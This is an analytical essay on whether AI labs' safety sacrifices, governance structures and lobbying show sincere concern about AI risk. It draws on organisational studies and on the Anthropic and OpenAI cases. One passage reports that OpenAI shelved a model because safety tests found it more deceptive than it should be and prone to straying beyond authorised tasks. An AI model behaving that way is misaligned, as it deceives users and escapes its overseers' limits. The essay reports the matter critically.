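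Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated more simply that if six more generations of Claude separate us from the point of no return, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He generously assumed that no progress happens during the waits. He still considered the offer hopelessly small, and objected that Amodei wouldn't adopt the longer wait unless competitors did the same. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it.

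Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He expected to gain that much time from coordination between companies and governments, and he called the 14-day wait a first small step. A year is more than a hundred times as long as the two or three days in Lifland's estimate. Six weeks may be a painful delay for a company in a close race and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

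The six weeks look even smaller given the faster pace of research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if the company had stopped all work for six weeks of the year, it would have made about 1.8 times as much progress as in a full year at the earlier pace.

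If Anthropic gets better at protecting its models during the delay, or finds a fault in its training methods, that could matter much more than the three days gained. The best evidence of this would be an outside assessment in January that compared the company's security and alignment work with its work in November.

| Decision | What Anthropic gave up | Main concern | Evidence that risk fell |
|---|---|---|---|
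| Biology safeguards | Some customers, for as long as the safeguards last | Misuse by individuals or groups | Anthropic blocked possible attempts, but the people involved could have tried other models |
| Holding back Mythos | Much of a lead of several months | Misuse for hacking | Defenders had early access, and a Chinese model nearly caught up by October |
| Refusing the Department of War | Government business and goodwill | Misuse by the state | Depends on the limits in OpenAI's agreement |
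| Delaying pretraining, waiting 14 days and moving staff | At least six weeks and the work of over 100 people | Loss of control, and theft of models | Lifland's model gives days for the delay and weeks for the wait |

### The leaked bill

If Soares is right that labs have a duty to change the circumstances that push them to race, laws are an obvious way to do it, so Anthropic's lobbying deserves at least as much attention as its delays.

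Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, goes through Anthropic's defence of its leaked draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said Congress had asked what Anthropic's policy proposals would look like as a bill. The draft would have replaced some state AI safety laws with federal ones. It would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request.

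Critics thought this gave up too much for too little. Calvin said the draft made it enormously difficult for the government to stop a dangerous system. Mowshowitz argued that the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also pointed out that the lab would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source on what was happening inside. The draft looked to him like a decision to put business interests first.

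A sincere company might have offered a compromise because it thought nothing stronger could pass. Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't limit regulation somewhere. He also admitted that the draft could be improved, promised to revise the language on state law, and said that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. The draft is therefore weak evidence of bad motives, but reasonable evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to accept in autumn 2026.

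Amodei took a firmer position in November. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, which states should be free to exceed in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on both points. Public criticism may have changed the company's position, or the company may just have got better at explaining it. The next draft it sends to Congress will be better evidence of its position than either essay.

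Supporting a strict law, like proposing any equal slowdown, is weak evidence of sincerity. But in Gan's race model, a common rule would reduce the danger far more than one lab's sacrifice. Judging a company by a list of its sacrifices will therefore tend to undervalue some of the most useful things it could do.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI is a useful comparison because people argue more about whether its founders acted from concern for safety. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, described how the company abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

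OpenAI lost revenue from a finished model only briefly, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had selfish reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want software that deceives them, and another incident so soon after the attack on Hugging Face would have been very embarrassing.

Even so, OpenAI ran a test, the model failed, and the company didn't release it. That is evidence that OpenAI's testing could affect a commercial decision, at least on that occasion. Anthropic's November delay was voluntary and wasn't triggered by a failed test, which makes it more generous but weaker evidence of what the company does when a finished product fails.

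The two companies have also begun to publish comparable figures on their models' abilities. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this with perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words, so lower scores are better. OpenAI has disclosed its models' perplexity, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026) followed with his company's figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also warned that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

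A lab gives up little by publishing these figures, though rivals can learn something about its progress from them. Publishing them is weak evidence of either company's sincerity, but it might still be useful, since something has to be measured before labs can agree to limit it.

### When a less trusted company does the same

If a company with a doubtful reputation makes similar sacrifices, people should probably think somewhat better of the company and also treat the sacrifices as weaker evidence of sincerity. In the hypothetical example from the discussion of signalling, half the labs were sincere, and 60% of sincere labs and 10% of insincere ones would make a certain sacrifice. A lab that made it therefore had an 86% chance of being sincere. If OpenAI's behaviour persuades someone that 40% of insincere labs would make it, that chance falls to 60%, and that person should also be less impressed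 when Anthropic makes it.

Alternatively, OpenAI's leaders may be more sincere than their critics believe. Jain and several colleagues signed a public call for tools to pace AI development, as did Amodei, according to the *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing requires little sacrifice, but the signatures suggest that concern about the technology isn't confined to one company. Under either explanation, a founder's reputation for sincerity predicts the company's behavior less well than it seemed to.

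The Hugging Face incident had given OpenAI its own reason to be careful, and governments were paying close attention. Amodei could still claim OpenAI's restraint as a success for the Race to the Top, because the news about GPT-6.1 came 16 days after he published his first essay on 12 September. OpenAI made the proposal on perplexity and Anthropic responded, so good practices can evidently spread from the less trusted company to the more trusted one.

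A few months of decisions at two companies is a very small sample. OpenAI would face a harder test if it had to give up something it couldn't recover within weeks. Anthropic has done so at least once, if Amodei is right about how much of its lead the Mythos delay used up, so the record still suggests that Anthropic is somewhat more willing to make sacrifices for safety. It is less clear that the two companies treat a worrying test result differently.

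### Stronger models after the call to slow down

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about eight weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of AI capability, and the new model raised the record on that index from 169 to 174. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, that is roughly four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same that month.

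To a critic, this looks like Anthropic asking everyone to slow down while it speeds up. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then stop and use its lead for alignment research, and finally go on to a decisive and very risky last stage. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it stops.

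Amodei replies that competing at the frontier has been part of the strategy for years, because strong models give Anthropic influence over everyone else. The release also did not break a promise, since he had said that pacing didn't mean halting training. Someone who wanted the whole industry to slow down, but feared what others would do if only Anthropic stopped, might well act this way.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post put that reasoning into numbers. If Amodei thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic gets there first and 60% when somebody else does, then dropping out would be a bad bet, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrifying. This explains well how a sincere person could continue. But the argument depends on two claims that critics dispute: that Anthropic would do much better than its rivals, and that its participation doesn't make everyone's chances worse.

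Mowshowitz accepts that rivals may copy Anthropic's safety practices, but he thinks they also copy its speed. He believes the industry's best practices are still nowhere near good enough, and if so, spreading them doesn't make up for speeding everyone up. He also points to an admission by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a lab that is behind. So the strategy may justify staying close to the front without justifying every effort to get ahead, and if Amodei's theory is right, Anthropic's comment about safety from second place was wrong.

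### Why the two lists can't be added up

Amodei claims that his list outweighs Calvin's, but people who disagree about the strategy will put the same item on different sides. The $500 billion of computing power, for example, is a necessary expense if leading the field makes the whole industry safer, but it may be the most harmful item on either list if leading mainly speeds everybody up. The Mythos delay can also be counted on either side, because it gave defenders time but used up part of a lead that Anthropic might have wanted to use later, when its models were more dangerous.

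People who agree about how much each of Anthropic's sacrifices reduced risk can still disagree about the company's overall effect. Suppose two observers both think that its nine decisions together lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. One believes that the company's presence at the frontier added 1 point by accelerating the field, so on balance the company lowered the risk by 1 point. The other believes that it added 5, so the company raised the risk by 3. If Anthropic made nine more equally useful sacrifices, the first observer would think it had lowered the risk by 3 points, and the second would think it had raised the risk by 1. They would still disagree about whether the company had made a catastrophe less likely.

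Enough sacrifices would satisfy the second observer, but only if each reduced the risk. The lists measure lost sales, lost months and political trouble, not reductions in risk. A company could suffer all three for a precaution that achieved nothing, or it could greatly reduce the risk by backing a law that put it at no disadvantage to its rivals.

The two observers would make more progress by looking for evidence of how much Anthropic has accelerated the field. For example, they could check how soon rivals matched each of its advances and whether those rivals were already working on the same methods. They could also look at which of its safety practices other companies adopted without a government asking them to.

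Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Keeping that promise would be a far larger sacrifice than any on his list, and it is the one that matters most if the pessimists are right. Outsiders could judge the promise better if Anthropic said in advance which test results or incidents would lead it to that conclusion.

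## Organisational studies: how companies depart from their founders' motives

Amodei couldn't keep his promise to halt Anthropic's work without other people's help. The directors might disagree with him, the staff might leave for a rival, and the company would still have to pay for the computing power it had ordered. Somebody else might also be chief executive by the time a halt was needed. Researchers who study organisations have long asked why companies act against their founders' wishes, and much of what they have found applies to AI labs.

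### Why a company has no single motive

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. These groups bargain over the company's goals but never fully settle their differences. They often avoid open conflict by attending to one goal at a time. A lab might therefore promise caution in its safety policy and quick delivery in its sales contracts, and notice the contradiction only when a test goes badly a week before a launch.

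A company can depart from its founders' motives without anyone being greedy. A lender wants its interest on time, a customer wants the model the salesperson described, and an engineer with a mortgage would like her shares to rise. All of them might be frightened of AI, but none decides how much risk the lab as a whole should take, so each can leave that worry to somebody else.

Hiring and promotion can also move a company away from its founders' motives, even if the founders themselves don't change. Suppose 90% of a lab's first 200 employees joined because they feared AI, and 40% of the next 4,800 did. Then 42% of all 5,000 joined for that reason. If the lab mainly promotes people who ship products, so that 20% of the other employees become managers but only 10% of the worried ones do, then only 27% of the new managers, who make the everyday decisions, would have joined because they feared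 AI.

### Money, staff, partners and successors

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual movement away from its founding purpose, often caused by the need for money. In 2025, when Anthropic was considering investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, Amodei told staff that the prospect of future funding could give such investors "some soft power". He proposed seeing how much money the company could get without accepting conditions, and refusing any conditions investors asked for later, which is harder for a company that will need more funding.

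Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, well above the $500 billion on Calvin's list. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue. Anthropic expects to grow, and it can pay for these orders only if it does. It has plenty of money in the short term, with $131 billion on hand even before it sold shares to the public, according to Mowshowitz.

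Growth in staff is another cause. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company now has more than 5,000 staff. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision. Five people are too few to represent the whole company, but their account is what one would expect of a company growing this fast.

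Partners can influence a company without holding voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also supply it with computing power and sell Claude to their own customers. Vonk notes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes through a limited number of customers and sales channels. If either partner objected to a safeguard, Anthropic would have to take the objection seriously.

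Founders also leave eventually, and their successors may not share their fears. Even founders who keep control may not stop a company from drifting from their original motives. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 share prospectus, and its founders kept a majority of the votes. But the motto wasn't legally binding, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

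### Managers' commitment and accidents at work

The motives of people at the top can still matter. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of what predicts safe behaviour and accidents. Groups of workers who agreed that their workplace took safety seriously had fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was −0.39, the strongest for any factor examined, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation in accidents. An individual worker's impression was a much weaker predictor, at −0.14.

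Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated these impressions into parts and found that workers' view of how committed management was to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries. But injuries predicted workers' impressions better than the impressions predicted injuries. People presumably think less of their managers after an accident, so the correlation can't all be due to managers preventing injuries.

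These studies measured how committed workers thought their managers were. A chief executive's private fear would affect the results only if it changed something workers could see, such as whether a supervisor got into trouble for stopping the production line. The equivalent at a lab would be whether researchers who delay a launch are later promoted.

Most of the studies also concern ordinary accidents, which can be a poor guide to rare disasters. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had wrongly taken its falling personal injury rates as a sign that it was managing the risk of explosions and leaks at its refineries. An AI lab could similarly become very good at stopping chatbots from giving harmful advice and wrongly assume that it was also getting better at preventing loss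 of control.

### Changes of owner

Nursing homes give some of the clearest evidence on incentives, because many have changed owners while doing the same work. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied American homes bought by private equity firms, which typically borrow heavily to buy a business and aim to sell it at a profit within several years. The homes attracted healthier patients after the purchase, which could have hidden a fall in quality. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, so the researchers accounted for the healthier intake by comparing people who lived closer to a private equity home with those who lived further away. They estimated that private equity ownership raised patients' mortality by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

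The nurses presumably didn't become less kind when the owner changed. They had fewer colleagues and worked under managers with different targets.

Profit-seeking owners don't always make an organisation more dangerous. Huang and Bowblis (2019), in *Private Equity Ownership and Nursing Home Quality*, found no fall in quality for long-stay residents in Ohio, at least in the short term. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after private equity firms bought companies listed on the stock market. One explanation is that managers no longer had to meet investors' expectations every quarter and could spend more on safety. The effect of profit-seeking owners depends on whether danger costs them money. A factory owner pays for injuries through insurance and lost work, whereas a nursing home can cut staff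 without many patients noticing in time to go elsewhere. AI labs look more like the nursing home, because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not customers and can't take their business away.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the seals. Managers appeared to have knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

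The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle's original design assumed that hot gas would never reach the seals. When engineers found damage after the second flight in 1981, they analysed it, concluded that the seals had enough margin, and approved the next flight. More damage appeared on later flights, and each time the engineers could point to earlier flights that had survived similar damage. They followed NASA's procedures and mostly believed they were being careful. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of damage the normalisation of deviance.

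The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. The temperature at launch was about 36°F (2°C). Schedule pressure contributed, but Vaughan thought it did so mainly by shaping what people regarded as normal, and much less by making anyone act against their conscience.

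This case shows that an organisation full of conscientious people can move a long way from its original standards. A lab could do the same if each new model behaved slightly worse in tests, caused no serious harm after release, and so became the standard for judging the next one. A single case can't show how often organisations change in this way, and the story looks much more obvious in hindsight.

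Anthropic has already had to replace one standard. It had used tests to rule out the possibility that its models could automate AI research, but by early 2026 the models were passing them, so it relied more on its staff's judgement that the models still couldn't do this. That judgement may well have been right, because a model can pass a weak test without being dangerous, but the shuttle engineers also had reasons at every step.

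### OpenAI from non-profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI changed its structure several times in its first ten years, and loosened some of its limits on profit along the way.

| Year | Change | Limit on the pursuit of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Founders set up a non-profit | No shareholders |
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its charter | A promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI, and help it instead |
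| 2019 | The non-profit creates a for-profit arm | A cap on returns, set at 100 times the investment for the first investors |
| 2025 | The for-profit arm becomes a public benefit corporation | The non-profit appoints the directors, and the cap disappears |

The charter's promise directly addressed the danger described in the race models. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, so it could sincerely believe in the promise and still never find a rival that qualified.

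The dismissal of Altman in November 2023 tested the non-profit's control of OpenAI. The directors had a duty to the mission and the power to dismiss the chief executive. They used that power on 17 November, saying they no longer had confidence in Altman's leadership. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

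This is strong evidence that a board can have the legal power to act and still be unable to use it. A lab consists largely of its staff and its access to computers, and the directors controlled neither. The episode is weaker evidence that commercial motives overrode safety concerns. Concerns about safety and commercialisation contributed to the dismissal, but so did allegations that Altman had been dishonest, and a law firm's later review concluded that the decision didn't arise from worries about product safety. Employees stood to lose money if a planned share sale fell through, but the board explained itself very badly, and many may have thought the directors were wrecking the company for no good reason.

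OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's rule, under which directors balance the mission against other interests. But the foundation's and the company's boards had almost the same members at the time, so the foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves.

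### What Musk's lawsuit revealed

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit's purpose. He asked for the two men's removal and more than $150 billion, which he said would go to the non-profit.

The three-week trial in Oakland ended on 18 May 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for two hours before finding that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the case. Because the jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, the verdict does not establish whether it abandoned its mission. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that he planned to appeal.

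*Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) notes that Musk and Altman agreed that building AI would take enormous sums of money. By Musk's account, he left after his co-founders decided to create a for-profit and wouldn't give him a fair share of it. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* says instead that he left in 2018 after failing to persuade the others to merge with Tesla or create a for-profit that he would lead. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, told the jury that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and had joined many of the discussions about a for-profit.

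In both versions, the founders considered a for-profit before OpenAI had a product to sell, and disagreed about who would control it. In a 2017 email that became public through the case, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control over AGI, the kind of danger the founders had set up OpenAI to prevent. Someone who sincerely feared AI in the wrong hands had good reason to fight over who would control it, so the quarrel is poor evidence that the original concern was fake. It is better evidence that sharing this concern wasn't enough for the founders to agree on how to run the company.

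The need for capital would probably have pushed any founders in this direction. The founders could have stayed a small non-profit that published research and criticised others, but they wanted to build the technology themselves.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and from the start they gave their own company some protection against departing from their motives. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

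Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter's sale to show how public benefit corporation status can matter. Musk offered far more than the company's advisers thought it was worth, so the directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

Public benefit corporation status lets directors put the public first but doesn't require it. Anthropic wrote that the legal form doesn't make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders", and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust for that reason. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance published in 2023, set out the original design. Trustees hold a special class of shares that earns them no money but lets them elect a growing number of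 directors.

Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of its directors. Ortutay explains that this majority is less secure than it sounds, because the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who decides if the two groups disagree, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

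The founders control the shareholders' three seats through a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Other shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they buy. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust has no expiry date, so the founders have dealt with succession by leaving it in place after they go. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on.

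### Criticisms of the trust, and some replies

Gadinis doubts that the trust could do much in a dispute while the founders remain. It can't make everyday decisions, and trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to remove them, and might not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees may not be a reliable safeguard, even though many of them joined because they feared AI. OpenAI's employees also had a reputation for caring about the mission, and they sided with their chief executive.

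Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October 2026 it had one empty seat and four members, none of whom became known for studying how AI systems go wrong. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke was chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

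That criticism is fair, but trustees need more than expertise. Two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 knew a great deal about AI policy and safety, and they still lost their seats. Staff and investors might find it harder to reject the judgement of a former central banker with no financial stake in the outcome. The trustees can also hire experts, although they would depend on Anthropic for much of the information they need.

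Outsiders would find it hard to enforce the trust's rules. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors who want to do so must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The founders own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, and the public offering added another 1.1 billion. A tenth of these shares would have cost about $23 billion at the offering price, and the true figure must be higher because other people own voting shares too. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but the trust exists to supervise the company and the founders.

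A defender could argue that shareholders' weakness is partly deliberate, since a large investor able to sue the trust might do so to stop a costly delay. The arrangement shields the founders' intentions from market pressure, but hardly anyone outside the company can then protect the public from the founders' mistakes.

### The promise to pause

A company can change course without changing leaders, as Anthropic did when it adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The first version, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to keep them safe, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 dropped that commitment. Amodei ran the company throughout, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust was in place when both versions were adopted.

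Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also promised a public roadmap of its safety work and a report on risks every three to six months. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the change at Anthropic, said he began pushing for it in February 2025 and that the process took a long time and a lot of effort. He wanted people to judge revisions on their merits, without assuming that any loosening was bad.

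There are strong arguments for the change. Gan's race model suggests that a lab that slows down alone achieves roughly a quarter of what a common rule would. It would also have been strange for Anthropic to keep a promise that it thought would make the world more dangerous. Some of the new duties may prove more useful than the old promise. For example, the board and the trust must both approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models have already created most of the danger.

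A promise does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. The old policy was most valuable when stopping meant falling behind, which is the situation that led Anthropic to change it. Anthropic still expects to hold back when it has a significant lead, but labs rarely have one. The new policy also calls for a strong argument that the risks are under control, but Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. This won't matter much to people who trust the company's judgement, but others have less to hold it to than before.

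Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and others came away from talking to Dario Amodei with the impression that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capability. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push it forward. Some employees later described the earlier restraint as a strategy the company had followed for a while, not a promise. Moskovitz may have heard more than Amodei meant, but supporters who relied on Amodei's motives to predict what the company would do were wrong.

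Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic learned that its rule was a mistake or merely found it inconvenient, because competition made the old rule a disadvantage and was also the best argument for dropping it. The leaders may not know either, since self-serving judgement can mislead people who are trying to be fair.

### Safety and shareholders after the flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total, by the time the sale closed the next day. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the company's public benefit status might make some investors value it less. The status can't have put off many investors, because the price was above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had originally proposed.

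The company told these investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside Anthropic shared the concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. These disclosures are weaker evidence of sincerity than voluntary statements would be, because American companies must disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and shareholders can sue them for omissions. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger, and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company.

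The founders' letter to investors is better evidence, because the law didn't require its promises. Vonk describes a commitment to keep advertising out of Claude, since advertising would create pressure to keep people using it for as long as possible. The founders also kept the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and gave the restricted release of Mythos as an example. An investor who bought shares after reading the letter can hardly complain of being misled if Anthropic later delays a model, but the letter doesn't commit the founders to delaying one.

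Mowshowitz, however, reads other parts of the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. He also concludes that the company will admit embedded evaluators but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. A month later, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible, because a limit on every company wouldn't put Anthropic behind its rivals. Together they suggest that if Congress does nothing, investors should expect the company to continue at full speed, apart from short delays such as those it announced in November.

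Studies of listed companies give some reason to worry about the pressure of quarterly results. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, and about 80% of those who answered said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found higher workplace injury rates at companies that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending seemed to explain part of the difference.

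Anthropic's founders are safer from this pressure than most executives, since ordinary shareholders can't vote them out. But they still need to pay staff partly in shares. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and nine days later its value had fallen much closer to $1 trillion. Engineers who had counted on the earlier price might be less patient with the next delay, or more tempted by a rival's offer.

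A stock market listing could also help outsiders. Gadinis expects much more information to come out, because investors will ask questions and the company will want to answer them. Investors are likely to ask mostly about revenue, but they'll also ask about a delay or a failed test if it affects revenue, and false answers could lead to lawsuits against the company.

Sharma proposes that before boards approve a launch, they plan for a 90-day delay and work out how it would affect cash, customers and pay. Anthropic could probably survive one easily. If a delay cost it a tenth of a quarter's revenue, it would lose about $1.7 billion, a little over 1% of the cash it had before the flotation. Deciding who could insist on a delay is harder. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.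 Hardly anyone could stop Amodei from delaying a launch, but if he wanted to go ahead and the trustees thought he was wrong, they would need the seventh director to agree with them. They would also need staff not to threaten to resign, as most of OpenAI's did in 2023 after its board fired Sam Altman.

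## Testimony from insiders and critics who accept that the motive is sincere

Employees can judge the sincerity of Anthropic's leaders better than outsiders can, and several have vouched for it in public. Some of them have quit because they think the company is making the world more dangerous. Others share most of those worries and still work there.

### Staying ahead for the sake of safety

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh left in about August 2026, partly after increasingly doubting that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, November 2026) expresses confidence that Amodei cares immensely about the world and that the company picks altruistic people. Zarkesh thinks the problem starts with what such people conclude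 from their own good intentions.

If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead looks like a way of doing good. A precaution that might lose the company its lead then seems to put safety at risk as well as money, so it becomes easier to give up. Over time, Zarkesh became disturbed by how strong an argument the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

The first part of this reasoning is valid, but it depends heavily on how dangerous the rivals are. Suppose Anthropic and one rival are equally likely to build the decisive AI system first, and Anthropic's would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Skipping a precaution would raise Anthropic's chance of being first to 60% and its system's risk to 12%. If the rival's system would carry a 20% risk, skipping the precaution raises the overall risk slightly, from 15% to 15.2%. If the rival's would carry a 30%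 risk, skipping it lowers the overall risk from 20% to 19.2%. A leader who cared only about humanity should therefore skip the precaution in the second case but not the first.

The rival can take shortcuts too. That could return the odds to even and raise the rival's risk from 30% to 32%. The overall risk would then be 22%, up from 20% at the start, although Anthropic's shortcut would have lowered it if the rival had taken none.

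Zarkesh thinks this reasoning explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh also mentions the abandoned promise to pause and a reversal over zero data retention, under which an AI company doesn't store a customer's requests. Anthropic had decided to end this arrangement, presumably because stored requests make misuse easier to find, but then changed its mind.

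This history fits Zarkesh's argument, but it would also fit a company that learned from experience that rivals listen more to a leader, which is what Amodei says happened. Zarkesh left before Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks, and gives the company a great deal of credit for that decision. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes risk falling behind, though not that it would accept a longer delay.

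### Why it helps to think badly of rivals

Zarkesh's most original point is that if Anthropic goes fast because nobody else can be trusted, every good thing it learns about OpenAI weakens its reason for going fast. Employees also have a personal reason to resist such news, since people who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh recognised the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

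In race-model terms, this incentive would keep enmity high. But it can't fully explain Anthropic's low opinion of OpenAI. Former employees told Nolan that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some said that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei also mattered. The founders held this opinion before they had a company to defend. They may also be right, since OpenAI has given critics many grounds for complaint. The incentive is more likely to affect whether Anthropic's leaders would notice if OpenAI improved.

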